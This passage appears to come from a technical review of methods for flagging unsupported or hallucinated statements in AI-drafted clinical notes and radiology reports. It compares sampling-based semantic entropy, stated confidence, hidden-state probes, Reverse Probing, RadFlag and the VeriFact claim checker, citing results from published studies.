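For a note with 29 claims and two questions per claim, this procedure would require writing 58 questions, generating 174 extra answers and grouping those answers. The model would also need the transcript in its input for every answer. Software could do this overnight for an audit, but a clinician waiting to sign would notice the delay, and the clinic would pay for the extra answers at every visit.

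The extra computation may not help much on long text. In Obeso and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.3-70B, a version of semantic entropy adapted to long factual texts had an AUROC of 0.71, the same as ordinary token entropy. Their adaptation differed from the original biography procedure, so the comparison doesn't show how well the best version would do.

Sampling doesn't require access to the model's internals, but it does require being able to run the same model again with the same transcript and instructions. Being able to control the temperature, which sets how random the choice of tokens is, also helps. Meyer and colleagues had to use the supplier's default temperature because the service through which they accessed Sonnet 5 didn't let them change it.

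### Stated confidence

A prompt can ask the model to follow each statement with a number from 0 to 100 for how likely the statement is to be right. A second request can instead show the model its own answer and ask for a rating. These methods add a few tokens or a short request, and they work without token probabilities. A prompt can also ask for words such as "likely" or "uncertain", but software then has to convert each word into a number before using it to flag statements.

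The model's confidence rating is itself generated text. Nothing in the procedure ensures that the rating reflects what made the answer right or wrong, so researchers have to measure how closely the two correspond.

#### Are the numbers calibrated?

*ConfidenceBench* tested 15 models released by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in 2025 and early 2026 on 200 multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact words of well-known books, and facts that nobody could work out without having been there. ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored the models with the Brier score:

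*B* = (1/*n*) Σ (*p* − *y*)²,

where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. A wrong answer stated with 90% confidence adds 0.81 to the sum, while a right one adds only 0.01. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% gives an expected score of 0.1875.

The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had Brier scores of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). Five of the 15 models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating their confidence accurately. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models at the time. A supplier that switches to a newer or cheaper model could therefore make its confidence scores worse. Because the Brier score also rewards accuracy, a poor score doesn't come from bad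 calibration alone.

Later models differ just as much in calibration. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average but answered correctly about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the easier version of the test and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

One possible cause of overconfidence is how companies train models after the initial stage. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites research suggesting that training on example answers tends to keep confidence calibrated, while training that rewards preferred answers tends to inflate it.

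#### Do the numbers rank errors?

An overconfident model can still be useful for flags if its wrong answers get lower numbers than its right ones. On this point the results range from excellent to useless:

| Study | Task | How well stated confidence ranked errors |
|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues | Trivia questions, two models | AUROC 0.956 and 0.937 |
| Khaitan and colleagues | Open problems in geometry, one model | AUROC 0.714 |
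| *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* | Guessing an author's age from writing, six models | No useful signal in five of the six |

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had a version of GPT-5.6 Sol estimate its chance of resolving each of 87 unsolved conjectures before it tried.

The trivia result was better than those from repeated sampling on the same questions, where agreement among answers had AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790. But each model made fewer than ten errors, so the figures are imprecise. Trivia questions also vary widely in obscurity, which may make doubtful answers easier to pick out. Wrong sentences in a clinical note may be harder to pick out, because most sentences restate something in the transcript and a wrong one can look as ordinary as the rest.

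Meyer and colleagues also tried a task closer to writing a clinical note. DeepSeek Flash wrote five claims about each of 20 people and gave its confidence in each claim. Confidence averaged 92% for claims that Wikipedia supported and 83% for the five that it contradicted. Reviewing only claims below 90% confidence would have missed one of those five errors, though five are too few to estimate a rate.

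A model's stated confidence also depends on how the prompt asks for it. When Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed but reworded the request, or asked for the chance of being wrong instead of right, the scores moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. These changes alone moved between 4% and 9% of the answers across an 80% threshold. Asgari and colleagues found that only 1.47% of note sentences were unsupported. If scores for notes were equally unstable, rewording the prompt could change more flags than there are unsupported sentences.

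*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. This is a particular risk for a hospital that runs a small model on its own computers to keep data private, because the model would give almost the same number for every sentence.

### Probes on internal activity

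A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. In the models used by Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, the list has between 2,048 and 5,120 numbers. A probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers and estimates some property of the text, such as whether a token belongs to a false statement. The usual form is

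*p* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*),

where **h** is the hidden state, **w** holds one weight for each number in it, *b* is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1.

To train a probe, researchers run the model on many texts, save the hidden states, and label each text or token as right or wrong. A standard statistical procedure then finds the probe's weights that best separate the two groups. The language model doesn't change. Running the trained probe takes almost no extra computation, because the model already computes the hidden states as it writes.

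A simple classifier is usually enough. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 ways of summarising a model's activity and found that simple probes on raw hidden states were hard to beat on familiar tasks. About 128 to 256 labelled answers were enough for useful results. Performance fell on a different kind of task, and it generally fell further with more complex classifiers.

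For notes, a few hundred labels would probably not be enough. If 1.47% of sentences are unsupported, 256 labelled sentences would contain about four errors. To collect 100 errors, clinicians would have to check about 6,800 sentences.

#### Labels without human readers

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained a probe using semantic entropy instead of human labels. For each question, they saved the hidden state from one answer, then sampled ten more answers and computed their semantic entropy. They sorted the entropies into high and low and trained the probe to predict the group from the hidden state. Once trained, the probe no longer needed the ten samples.

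These probes performed better on new tasks than probes trained directly on whether answers were correct, but they did not match full sampling. They also learn from labels that mark a mistake as safe if the model repeats it every time, because a repeated answer has low semantic entropy.

Kossen and colleagues' probes gave each short answer a single score. Obeso and colleagues wanted a score for every token in a long text, which is closer to what a highlight in a note requires. They had models write long, detailed answers and used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to find and check each name, date, citation or similar detail. They labelled every token in an unsupported detail "hallucinated".

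This labelling was cheaper than employing experts, but it agreed with a human checker on only 84% of 50 details. When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling found 80.6% of them and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unchanged details as errors.

When a detail such as "born in 2002" is wrong, the error may be only in the last digits, so it makes little sense to teach the probe that "born" is an error. Obeso and colleagues began by training on every token, then gradually shifted to scoring each detail by the token the probe rated most likely to be wrong, so that the probe could learn to react to the digits.

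On Llama-3.3-70B, the simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87 on long factual texts, compared with 0.71 for both token entropy and semantic entropy. A stronger version, which also trained small add-ons inside the language model, had an AUROC of 0.90. When set to wrongly flag 10% of correct details, it caught 72% of the wrong ones. Obeso and colleagues judged this too unreliable for practical use. If it performed equally well on 1,000 note sentences, 15 of them wrong, it would catch about 11 errors and raise about 98 false alarms.

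Obeso and colleagues trained the probe to find details that are false in the world at large, but many errors in clinical notes are details that contradict the source. In the Fox census, for example, a scribe replaced ibuprofen with nifedipine. Nifedipine is a real drug, and only the transcript can show that this patient doesn't take it.

### Do models carry internal traces of missing support?

The success of probes has encouraged the broader claim that a model's internal activity differs between when it has information behind a statement and when it is filling a gap, even if the text sounds equally confident. Kossen and colleagues found some evidence for this. Their probes could partly predict semantic entropy from the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model began its answer.

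Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, accept that the traces exist but argue that hidden states mainly show whether the model is recalling something it learned in training, rather than whether the statement is true.

A language model completing a sentence about where a woman called Brenda Johnston was born may name Portland even if it has learned nothing about her. Completing the same sentence about Barack Obama, it may wrongly name Chicago because his name often appears with that city in the training text. The same association helps the model when Chicago is the right answer.

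Cheang and colleagues separated the two kinds of error by blocking the flow of information from the person's name to the end of the sentence and measuring how much the model's prediction changed. A large change meant that the model had relied on what it had learned about the person. In Llama-3-8B, methods for detecting errors had AUROCs of about 0.86 to 0.93 for wrong answers that did not depend on this learned information, and about 0.48 to 0.69 for those that did. The low end of the second range is no better than guessing.

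If the same holds for notes, internal signals would be weakest on errors that follow a familiar pattern. "Paracetamol 500 mg" and "lungs clear on auscultation" are common phrases, and their hidden states may look the same whether or not the doctor said them. Nobody has shown this for AI scribes. Cheang and colleagues studied factual questions without a source text, where the model could draw only on its training.

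#### Why a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information

A probe can predict errors from a language model's hidden states, but this doesn't mean the model uses the same information when it writes.

In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr and colleagues gave several open models a source text and a response written by another model. For each open model, they trained a probe to detect whether the response contained anything the source did not support. The probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.879 to 0.894. When they instead asked the same models directly whether any part of the response was unsupported, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score, the AUROCs ranged from 0.418 to 0.728. The models' answers evidently did not reflect all the information the probes could detect, though the researchers tried only one prompt and a better one might have narrowed the gap.

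A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. In the same dataset, response length alone predicted unsupported content with an AUROC of 0.664, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting long responses. When Rathmayr and colleagues compared only responses of similar length, the best probe's AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.894 to 0.881, though other shortcuts may remain. A flexible probe can also memorise its training examples. One version had an AUROC of 0.9995 on the responses it was trained on but only about 0.80 on new ones.

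To show that a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information inside the model and see whether the output changes. Obeso and colleagues cite experiments of this type that found internal features which indicate whether a model recognises a person or thing and affect whether it answers or declines.

How long a probe stays accurate depends partly on why it works. This matters even if a hospital wants only accurate flags and does not care whether the model uses the information the probe detects. A probe that has learned to detect long responses, or the habits of one specialty's notes, may fail without warning when the template changes.

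### What a hospital can use when it sees only the finished text

Most of these signals require the supplier's cooperation. The table shows which ones become available as a hospital gets more access:

| What the hospital has | Signals it can compute |
|---|---|
| The finished note only | Probabilities or probe scores from another model, which has no source to compare the note with |
| The note and its transcript | The same scores from another model that has also read the transcript |
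| The recording, and permission to run it through the scribe again | Discrete semantic entropy |
| The ability to send its own prompts to the writing model | Stated confidence and discrete semantic entropy |
| Token probabilities as well | Token entropy and full semantic entropy |
| The model itself, running on computers the hospital controls | All of these, and probes on the writing model |

A hospital can't tell from the finished note alone how uncertain the model was when writing it. The supplier could print a model's stated confidence next to each sentence, but the hospital couldn't inspect the model or prompt that produced the number. It would have to trust the number and test it on its own notes.

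Fox and colleagues replayed audio to two of their products, so a hospital could in principle produce ten notes from one recorded consultation and look for claims that change. This might suit an occasional audit, but few clinics could replay a fifteen-minute visit ten times before the doctor signs the note.

Using a second model is more practical. The hospital, or a company working for it, installs an open model whose internals it can read and passes the finished note through it. The second model generates no text, but software records the probability it assigns to each word of the note or applies a probe to its hidden states. *Reverse Probing* (Xiao, Soni and Wang, 2026) uses this approach for clinical summaries, and *Grounding Probes* uses it for general text. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe trained on one model also works on text written by another, with an AUROC typically within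 0.02 to 0.04 of its result on the first model's own text.

The resulting score reflects how the second model processes the text, so it does not measure the writing model's doubt. This may not matter much, since a clinician needs to know whether the sentence is supported. However, the second model needs the transcript, so the hospital has little time to run the check if the product deletes transcripts soon after the visit.

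The published results also don't yet show that this approach can highlight sentences in a note. Rathmayr and colleagues' probe produces a single score for the whole response. It did worst on summaries, with AUROCs of 0.770 to 0.838, and a visit note is a kind of summary. The texts came from models released in 2023, and about a third of the texts contained unsupported content. None of the results concern medicine.

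## How well do those signs mark unsupported clinical text?

Xiao and colleagues tested the second-model approach on discharge summaries written for patients. Their method, Reverse Probing, scores every token, so in principle it could highlight a single wrong drug or dose. Other groups have tried to mark doubtful sentences in AI-drafted X-ray reports by generating each report several times.

### Reading a summary with and without the record

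Reverse Probing starts with a finished summary and the part of the hospital record that describes the patient's stay. Software feeds both to a language model and notes, at each position, the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. It then repeats the pass with the summary alone. The model's weights stay frozen. The change in log probability at token *t* is

Δ = ln *p*(*t* | record, earlier tokens) − ln *p*(*t* | earlier tokens).

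A positive value means that the record made the token more likely, as one would expect for a supported fact. A negative value means that the record made it less likely, which may indicate a contradiction. Some invented probabilities show the range:

| Token in the summary | Without the record | With the record | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "metoprolol", which the record mentions | 2% | 60% | +3.4 |
| "50 mg", where the record has 25 mg | 30% | 2% | −2.7 |
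| "clear" after "lungs", which the record does not mention | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| "the" | 90% | 90% | 0 |

Values near zero are the hardest to interpret. They can come from an unsupported stock phrase such as "clear" or from a word such as "the" that needs no support. A supported drug name can also score near zero the second time it appears, because the first mention makes it predictable in both passes. Text with positive values can still contain an error. In the invented cough note, "500 mg" would probably score well because the doctor said "two 500 mg tablets", but the draft omits "two", so there is no token to score for the missing word.

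Xiao and colleagues therefore combine Δ with other measurements of the model's activity instead of applying a simple cut-off to it. There are up to 454 of these measurements per token in the smaller models and 886 in the largest, including entropy, hidden states, how strongly the model attends to the record, and the probabilities of neighbouring tokens. They then train a classifier on passages that medical experts have marked as unsupported. Their main classifier, XGBoost, combines many small decision trees.

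The most consistently useful measurement, which is closely related to Δ, was the change in a total of the model's raw scores for all possible tokens. The average probability of the nearby tokens came next, which makes sense because an unsupported fact usually covers several words. But even the top measurement accounted for only 2.65% of XGBoost's improvement on average. A flag from this system combines many small contributions, so it would be hard to explain simply to the clinician.

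### Good ranking, many false flags

The data were 200 summaries based on records from one Boston hospital, 100 written by doctors and 100 by a language model. Two medical experts had marked every passage that the description of the hospital stay did not support. These passages made up 7.33% of the tokens in the doctor-written summaries (about three passages per summary) and 2.05% in the model-written ones (about one per summary).

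The table gives the results for two models with medical training, BioMistral-7B and OpenBioLLM-8B:

| Score | Doctor-written: AUROC | AUPRC | Model-written: AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Token entropy | 0.43–0.48 | 0.07–0.08 | 0.44–0.54 | 0.04 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.58–0.64 | 0.09 | 0.54–0.55 | 0.07–0.11 |
| Reverse Probing with XGBoost | 0.88–0.89 | 0.50–0.55 | 0.88–0.94 | 0.23–0.29 |

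Token entropy, the signal that takes the least compute, was close to useless. Reverse Probing ranked tokens far better. With OpenBioLLM-8B, its AUROC was higher on the model-written summaries than on the doctor-written ones (0.94 versus 0.88), but its AUPRC was lower (0.29 versus 0.50).

The reason is that errors are rarer in the model-written summaries, and AUROC does not reflect how rare errors are. These summaries contain about 48 supported tokens for each unsupported one, so if even a small share of the supported tokens cross the threshold, false flags outnumber the real errors. The clinician would see those false flags, so AUPRC is the better guide. An AUPRC of 0.29 means that, averaged over the levels of recall, about three in ten flagged tokens are unsupported.

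That is still 14 times better than guessing, so a clinician who can check only a few phrases would do much better with these flags than without them. The model-written set more closely resembles an AI scribe's drafts, so its lower AUPRC is more relevant.

### How far the result can be trusted

The study is small. Xiao and colleagues trained on 80% of the summaries and tested on the rest, and 20 model-written summaries contain only about 23 unsupported passages. Xiao and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and some differences between results look like chance. For example, with Llama-3.1-8B and CatBoost, another tree-based classifier, AUPRC on the model-written summaries fell from 0.28 to 0.23 when the number of measurements rose from 204 to 454.

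The six models are open models from 2023 and 2024, and the larger ones did worse. Mistral-7B had the best AUPRCs, 0.60 on the doctor-written summaries and 0.31 on the model-written ones. The two 70-billion-parameter models reached only 0.36 to 0.39 on the doctor-written summaries and 0.19 to 0.21 on the model-written ones. Xiao and colleagues suggest that large models are more overconfident, or that the measurements sampled too few of their layers. The sampling explanation is doubtful, because the largest set of measurements covered the hidden states of every layer. A hospital could still use a small model to check drafts from a large one, but a newer model would not necessarily make a better checker.

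The table's comparison with other methods is also less clear than it looks. Semantic entropy needs repeated answers to compare, and a finished summary has none, so Xiao and colleagues had the model explain each sentence ten times and measured how much the explanations differed. But a model can explain "continue your metoprolol" the same way ten times whether or not the record mentions metoprolol. The poor result is therefore weak evidence about how well semantic entropy would work if a hospital ran its scribe ten times on one recording.

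Reverse Probing also had the advantage of being the only method that learned from the experts' marks. Its AUPRC on the doctor-written summaries was up to 6.6 times that of the best alternative, but part of this gain must come from the marks rather than from how it measures the model's activity. Training a classifier on the same marks, using only the words of the summary, would help separate the two effects.

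The score is easier to understand as a detector of unsupported text than as the model's uncertainty, which is how Xiao and colleagues describe it. It comes from a classifier trained to reproduce experts' marks, and none of the models they probed had written the summaries.

The method is also fast enough to run before the clinician signs the note. Scoring 100 summaries took about 17 minutes on one high-end processor, or about ten seconds each, including training the classifier. The methods based on repeated sampling took seven to eight hours.

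### Does unsupported mean wrong?

The experts compared each summary with only one section of the record. In one example from Xiao and colleagues, the summary includes an instruction for a patient with double vision to continue the home dose of metoprolol and simvastatin. The instruction counts as unsupported because it isn't backed up by the description of the hospital stay, but a medication list elsewhere in the record might well confirm it.

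Such cases seem to be common, because the share of unsupported tokens was more than three times as high in the doctors' summaries as in the model's. The doctors probably used the rest of the record and their own memory of the patient, while the model had only the section it was given. It is possible, but less likely, that doctors invent more than language models do.

If so, some of Reverse Probing's success on the doctor-written summaries consists of flagging true statements that came from somewhere else. A clinician who checked those flags would have nothing to correct. To find out how many flags lead to a correction, researchers would have to check the marked passages against the whole record, preferably with the treating clinician.

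### Sampling flags on X-ray reports

A model that drafts an imaging report works from an image instead of a text. Researchers usually judge the draft against the radiologist's own report, so a true finding that the radiologist left out can count as an error.

Errors are much more common in this task than in summaries. *HalluCXR* (2026) reports hallucinations in 62% to 82% of model outputs about chest X-rays, with about 71% for both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. These rates come from automatic keyword matching.

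Zhang, Sambara and colleagues (2024), in *RadFlag*, tried sampling on two report-writing models, MedVersa and RaDialog. For each X-ray, the model wrote one report at a low temperature and ten more at a higher one. GPT-4 then counted how many of the ten supported each sentence of the first report. The software flagged a MedVersa sentence if fewer than six did, and a RaDialog sentence if fewer than four did. The researchers set these thresholds on 300 reports, aiming to limit false flags, and tested them on another 208:

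| | MedVersa | RaDialog |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that were wrong | 37% | 48% |
| Flags that marked a wrong sentence (precision) | 73% | 71% |
| Wrong sentences that got a flag (recall) | 28% | 24% |
| Right sentences that got a flag | 6% | 9% |

The 73% precision is much higher than anything Reverse Probing achieved, but more than a third of MedVersa's sentences were wrong to begin with, so a flag only doubled the chance of finding an error. If the method worked equally well on notes with the 1.47% error rate that Asgari and colleagues found, only about 7% of its flags would be right.

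Most errors had no flag. Even the MedVersa reports with fewer than two flagged sentences contained 1.9 wrong sentences on average, so a radiologist couldn't treat a report with few flags as safe.

GPT-4 also compared the sentences with the radiologist's report and labeled the wrong ones. It agreed with clinicians on 84% of 547 sentences. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that using GPT-4 for both flagging and labeling could inflate the results, because the same mistake could affect both.

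Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation*, replaced GPT-4 with RadGraph, a program that extracts clinical facts from a report. Each fact is a body part, or a finding together with whether it is present, absent or uncertain. The doubt score of a sentence *s* is the average share of its facts that are missing from each of *T* sampled reports:

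*U*(*s*) = (1/*T*) Σ (1 − |*g*(*s*) ∩ *g*(*r*)| / |*g*(*s*)|),

where *g* gives the set of facts in a text and the sum runs over the sampled reports *r*. If a sentence contains two facts, and five of ten sampled reports contain both while the other five contain one, its doubt is 0.25.

In RaDialog's reports, the most doubtful sentence was also the least accurate in 82.9% of cases, but the least doubtful sentence was the most accurate in only 59.1%. A second model gave almost the same figures. Sampling was therefore better at finding a bad sentence than at showing that a sentence was good. Wang and colleagues attribute this difference to hallucinations that the model repeats consistently. RadGraph measured both doubt and accuracy, so its mistakes may have inflated both figures. The 82.9% is also hard to judge without knowing how often a random choice would succeed.

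#### Weak signals for a collapsed lung

Both studies found that sampling worked less well on some kinds of finding. Wang and colleagues measured the correlation between uncertainty and accuracy for whole reports, where −1 would be perfect and 0 useless. It was −0.53 overall but only −0.08 for reports on pneumothorax, a collapsed lung that can be an emergency. They suggest the model was trained on too few examples, since only about 1% of its training cases had a pneumothorax.

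In the MedVersa reports, sampling flagged 54 wrong and 9 right sentences about tubes and other devices. For the lining of the lungs, the category that includes pneumothorax, it flagged 9 wrong and 7 right sentences. A radiologist who had learned to trust the flags on devices would be misled by the flags in this category.

#### Later tests

*Hallucination Detection and Correction in Medical VLMs via Counter-Evidence Verification* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) retested the older methods on four other models, using the same public collection of chest X-rays. The AUROCs were close to guessing, at 0.53 to 0.57 for RadFlag and 0.53 to 0.59 for semantic entropy, but the two methods' AUPRCs ranged from 0.71 to 0.93.

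The discharge summaries showed the opposite pattern, a high AUROC and a low AUPRC. Here most of the test items evidently contained hallucinations, so even random flags would usually have been right. To judge a product by either measure, a hospital also needs the supplier to report the share of passages that were wrong.

The retest has weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues were promoting a competing method and used software to label their data, and one pair of RadFlag results appears twice in their table for different models and datasets, which may be a copying error. But RadFlag's original results support a similar conclusion. If each sentence is counted as either flagged or not flagged, the figures in the table above give AUROCs of about 0.61 for MedVersa and 0.58 for RaDialog.

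Zhou and colleagues' own method covers the part of the image that a statement refers to and has the model write the report again. If the statement reappears, it probably didn't come from that part of the image. This raised the AUROC only to between 0.57 and 0.64. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea further and reports an AUPRC of 0.90 on the same X-ray collection, compared with 0.85 for earlier methods, but a score this high again has to be compared with the share of phrases that were wrong.

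Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, trained a small medical model to state its confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence, which avoided sampling. In training, the reward was proportional to ln *p* if the radiologist's report supported the sentence and ln(1 − *p*) if it did not, where *p* is the stated confidence rescaled to 0 to 1. The expected reward is highest when *p* equals the true chance that the report supports the sentence.

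Training raised the AUROC for sentences from 0.56 to 0.63. The effect on a reader is easier to see from the share of sentences that the radiologist's report supported:

| Stated confidence | Sentences | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 6,317 | 42% |
| 6 or more | 4,634 | 47% |
| 8 or more | 2,106 | 56% |
| 10 | 53 | 64% |

The confidence scores are informative, since support rises at each step. But more than a third of the sentences with full confidence were still unsupported, so a radiologist could not safely skip the check at any level. Bani-Harouni and colleagues also had three clinicians rate 50 reports. Confidence in the whole report matched their judgement with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.64, depending on how the researchers combined the ratings. This is a modest result, but before training the match was no better than chance.

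### Differences between specialties and question types

If flags on X-ray reports work better for devices than for collapsed lungs, flags on notes may work better in some clinics than in others. Testoni and Calixto looked for such differences in answers to 1,810 medical exam questions from eleven specialties. They had each model answer every question ten times and used semantic entropy as the doubt score. These are some of the results for OpenAI's GPT-4.1:

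| Specialty | Right answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical psychology | 94% | 0.95 |
| Cardiology | 89% | 0.90 |
| Pediatrics | 90% | 0.84 |
| Gastroenterology | 90% | 0.75 |
| Clinical laboratory science | 93% | 0.71 |
| Speech and language pathology | 31% | 0.50 |

GPT-4.1 was about equally accurate in cardiology and gastroenterology, but its doubt scores separated right from wrong answers much better in cardiology. Some of this difference may be chance, because the model got only about 15 of the 145 questions wrong in each specialty. In speech and language pathology, where every model did little better than guessing among the four options, the doubt scores had no value.

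The pattern also changed with the model. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini had a lower AUROC than GPT-4.1 in cardiology (0.72) but a higher one in laboratory science (0.81). A supplier that switches models could therefore improve the flags in one department and make them worse in another.

Testoni and Calixto also sorted the questions by type, such as diagnosis, treatment, definitions and procedures. Models were generally least accurate on questions about procedures, and their doubt scores were less informative on the harder types. OpenBioLLM-70B answered the most procedure questions correctly, but its doubt scores were at their worst on those questions. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, was the least accurate overall, but its doubt scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other model's on every type of question. A hospital therefore can't assume that the most accurate model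 has the best flags.

In another test, the software gave a set of possible answers instead of a score. The researchers sized the sets so that 90% of them should contain the right answer. With Llama-3.1-70B, only 85.5% did, and the rate was below 90% in all six specialties tested.

One promising signal requires less computation. Some models write out their reasoning, and Testoni and Calixto counted the tokens, questions and uses of the word "Wait" in it. A simple formula based on these counts performed almost as well as semantic entropy in the common specialties, without repeated sampling. In the less common ones, it worked for one of the two models but was only a little help with the other.

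Exam questions are only indirect evidence about notes. Each question has four options and one right answer, so grouping ten answers by meaning only requires comparing letters, whereas a note contains many claims that can't be grouped that way.

The errors differ too, because an exam question tests medical knowledge, while a wrong sentence in a note often departs from what the doctor and patient said. The AUROCs in the table therefore don't predict which department's notes would get the better flags, but they are a reason for hospitals to test the flags separately on each department's notes.

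## Does checking the draft against its source work better?

A language model's doubt score is an indirect way to find errors in a note. Many of those errors are departures from what the doctor and patient said, and software can look for them directly by comparing each claim in the draft with the source.

### How claim checking works

The usual method has four steps:

1. A language model splits the draft into short statements that each make one claim.
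2. Software searches the source for the passages most relevant to each claim.
3. A language model reads the claim next to those passages, decides whether they support it, and usually gives a reason.
4. The software marks the claims that fail, or else rewrites or deletes them.

Three claims from the invented cough note would come out like this:

| Claim in the draft | What the transcript contains | Verdict |
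|---|---|---|
| A chest X-ray is to be arranged | The doctor's plan for an X-ray | Supported |
| Each dose of paracetamol is 500 mg | Advice to take up to two 500 mg tablets | Contradicted |
| The lungs were clear | Nothing about the lungs | Not mentioned |

Both wrong phrases are common in notes, so doubt scores may miss them. Claim checking can still catch them because its result depends on the transcript, not on how predictable the wording was. The method also works on a finished note from any product, if the hospital has the source. A contradicted claim comes with evidence that the clinician can check quickly, in this case the doctor's words about two tablets.

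This method can miss errors too. If the first step turns the dose sentence into "The patient can take 500 mg paracetamol tablets", the check misses the error because that statement is true. The penicillin allergy is missing from the draft, so it never becomes a claim to check. The check also treats the transcript as correct, so it can't catch speech-recognition errors.

Cost is not a serious obstacle. The repeated searches and reviews that Fox and colleagues ran cost about $530 for 565 notes, or less than a dollar per note. However, the procedure sends every transcript and note to two outside companies, so a hospital would need data agreements with both before using it on real visits.

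### A test on hospital records

In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) tested claim checking on the part of a discharge summary that narrates the hospital stay. They used the records of 100 patients from one Boston hospital. For each patient, a doctor had written an account of the stay at the time, and Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, wrote another from the patient's notes. The same model, with different prompts, split both accounts into claims and judged them.

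Their software, VeriFact, also splits the rest of the record into single facts. For each claim, it retrieves up to 50 facts that are close in meaning or wording and passes them to the judging model, along with the date and type of the note each came from. The model then labels the claim "Supported" if the record fully backs it, "Not Supported" if the record contradicts it or backs only part of it, or "Not Addressed" if the record doesn't mention it.

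In one model-written account, doctors put a breathing tube into a patient because of worsening septic shock. This explanation was plausible because the patient did have septic shock, but the nursing notes showed that the tube was for a procedure. VeriFact marked the claim Not Supported and gave this discrepancy as the reason.

To judge the verdicts, 25 clinicians labelled 13,290 statements, with three clinicians labelling each one. The majority label was treated as correct, and additional clinicians settled the cases where all three differed. The first round took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per label. At that pace, checking a typical model-written account of 28 claims by hand would take over an hour.

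Chung and colleagues tried both single claims and whole sentences as the unit to check. These are the best results for each:

| Account | Unit | Agreement between clinicians | VeriFact's agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written | Single claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Model-written | Sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |
| Doctor-written | Single claims | 73.3% | about 65% |
| Doctor-written | Sentences | 66.6% | about 67% |

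The journal *NEJM AI* published a later version of the study. The study's data release, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), contains 13,070 statements and the verdicts of nine judging models. Fox and colleagues cite 93.2% agreement with clinicians (95% confidence interval 92.3% to 94.0%) as the study's best result on generated summaries.

The number of facts retrieved mattered more than any other setting. In the 2025 study, agreement on single claims in the model-written accounts rose from 65.4% with five facts to 83.2% with fifty when using one search method. Poor retrieval produces false flags because a true claim looks unsupported if the search misses the one note that supports it. Checking an AI scribe's note should be easier in this respect, because a language model can usually read the whole transcript of a visit, as the models in the Fox census did.

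#### Is VeriFact better than a clinician?

Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact checks facts against a record better than the average clinician. The table doesn't establish that, because it compares VeriFact with a majority vote but clinicians with one another. Two people who each make occasional mistakes agree with each other less often than either agrees with the right answer. If two clinicians independently gave the right answer 92% of the time, they would agree about 85% of the time.

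The 84.7% agreement on sentences therefore suggests that each clinician is right about 92% of the time, almost the same as VeriFact. By the same reasoning, the 88.5% agreement on single claims suggests that each clinician is right about 94% of the time, which is better than VeriFact's 88.8%. These estimates are approximate because they assume two possible answers and independent mistakes. Even so, "about as good as a clinician" is a fairer description of VeriFact than "better".

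### What 93% agreement leaves out

High agreement is easy to reach when most claims are correct. In an example that Chung and colleagues print in full, VeriFact labeled 27 of 30 claims as supported. If those labels are right, software that approved every claim without checking it would have reached 90% agreement and found none of the three errors.

Visit notes make the problem worse because errors in them are rarer. If about 15 sentences in 1,000 are unsupported, a checker that approved every sentence would reach 98.5% agreement. A checker with 93.2% agreement would be wrong about 68 sentences. Even if it caught all 15 errors, it would also flag 68 supported sentences, so only 18% of its flags would be right. VeriFact's agreement might well be higher on such notes, since it is good at recognising supported claims, but the overall 93.2% figure can't show whether it is. A hospital needs the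 precision and recall for unsupported claims, measured on drafts with a realistic share of errors.

The clinicians' labels are also least reliable for the claims that matter most. Where at least one of the three clinicians chose Not Supported, agreement between pairs of clinicians fell to 31–34%. If two of the three choose the same label, one pair in three agrees, so agreement this low means the clinicians were rarely unanimous that a claim lacked support. Treating the majority label as correct hides these splits and makes the test look more certain than it was.

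VeriFact's verdicts could be unstable too. One claim was that a patient's confusion came from taking Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone. A nurse had recorded the mix-up, while physicians had attributed the confusion to infection. The software judged the claim Not Supported when the seven retrieved facts were sorted by relevance, but Supported when the same facts were sorted by date. Chung and colleagues found that the order made little difference to overall agreement, but a clinician would see verdicts on individual claims.

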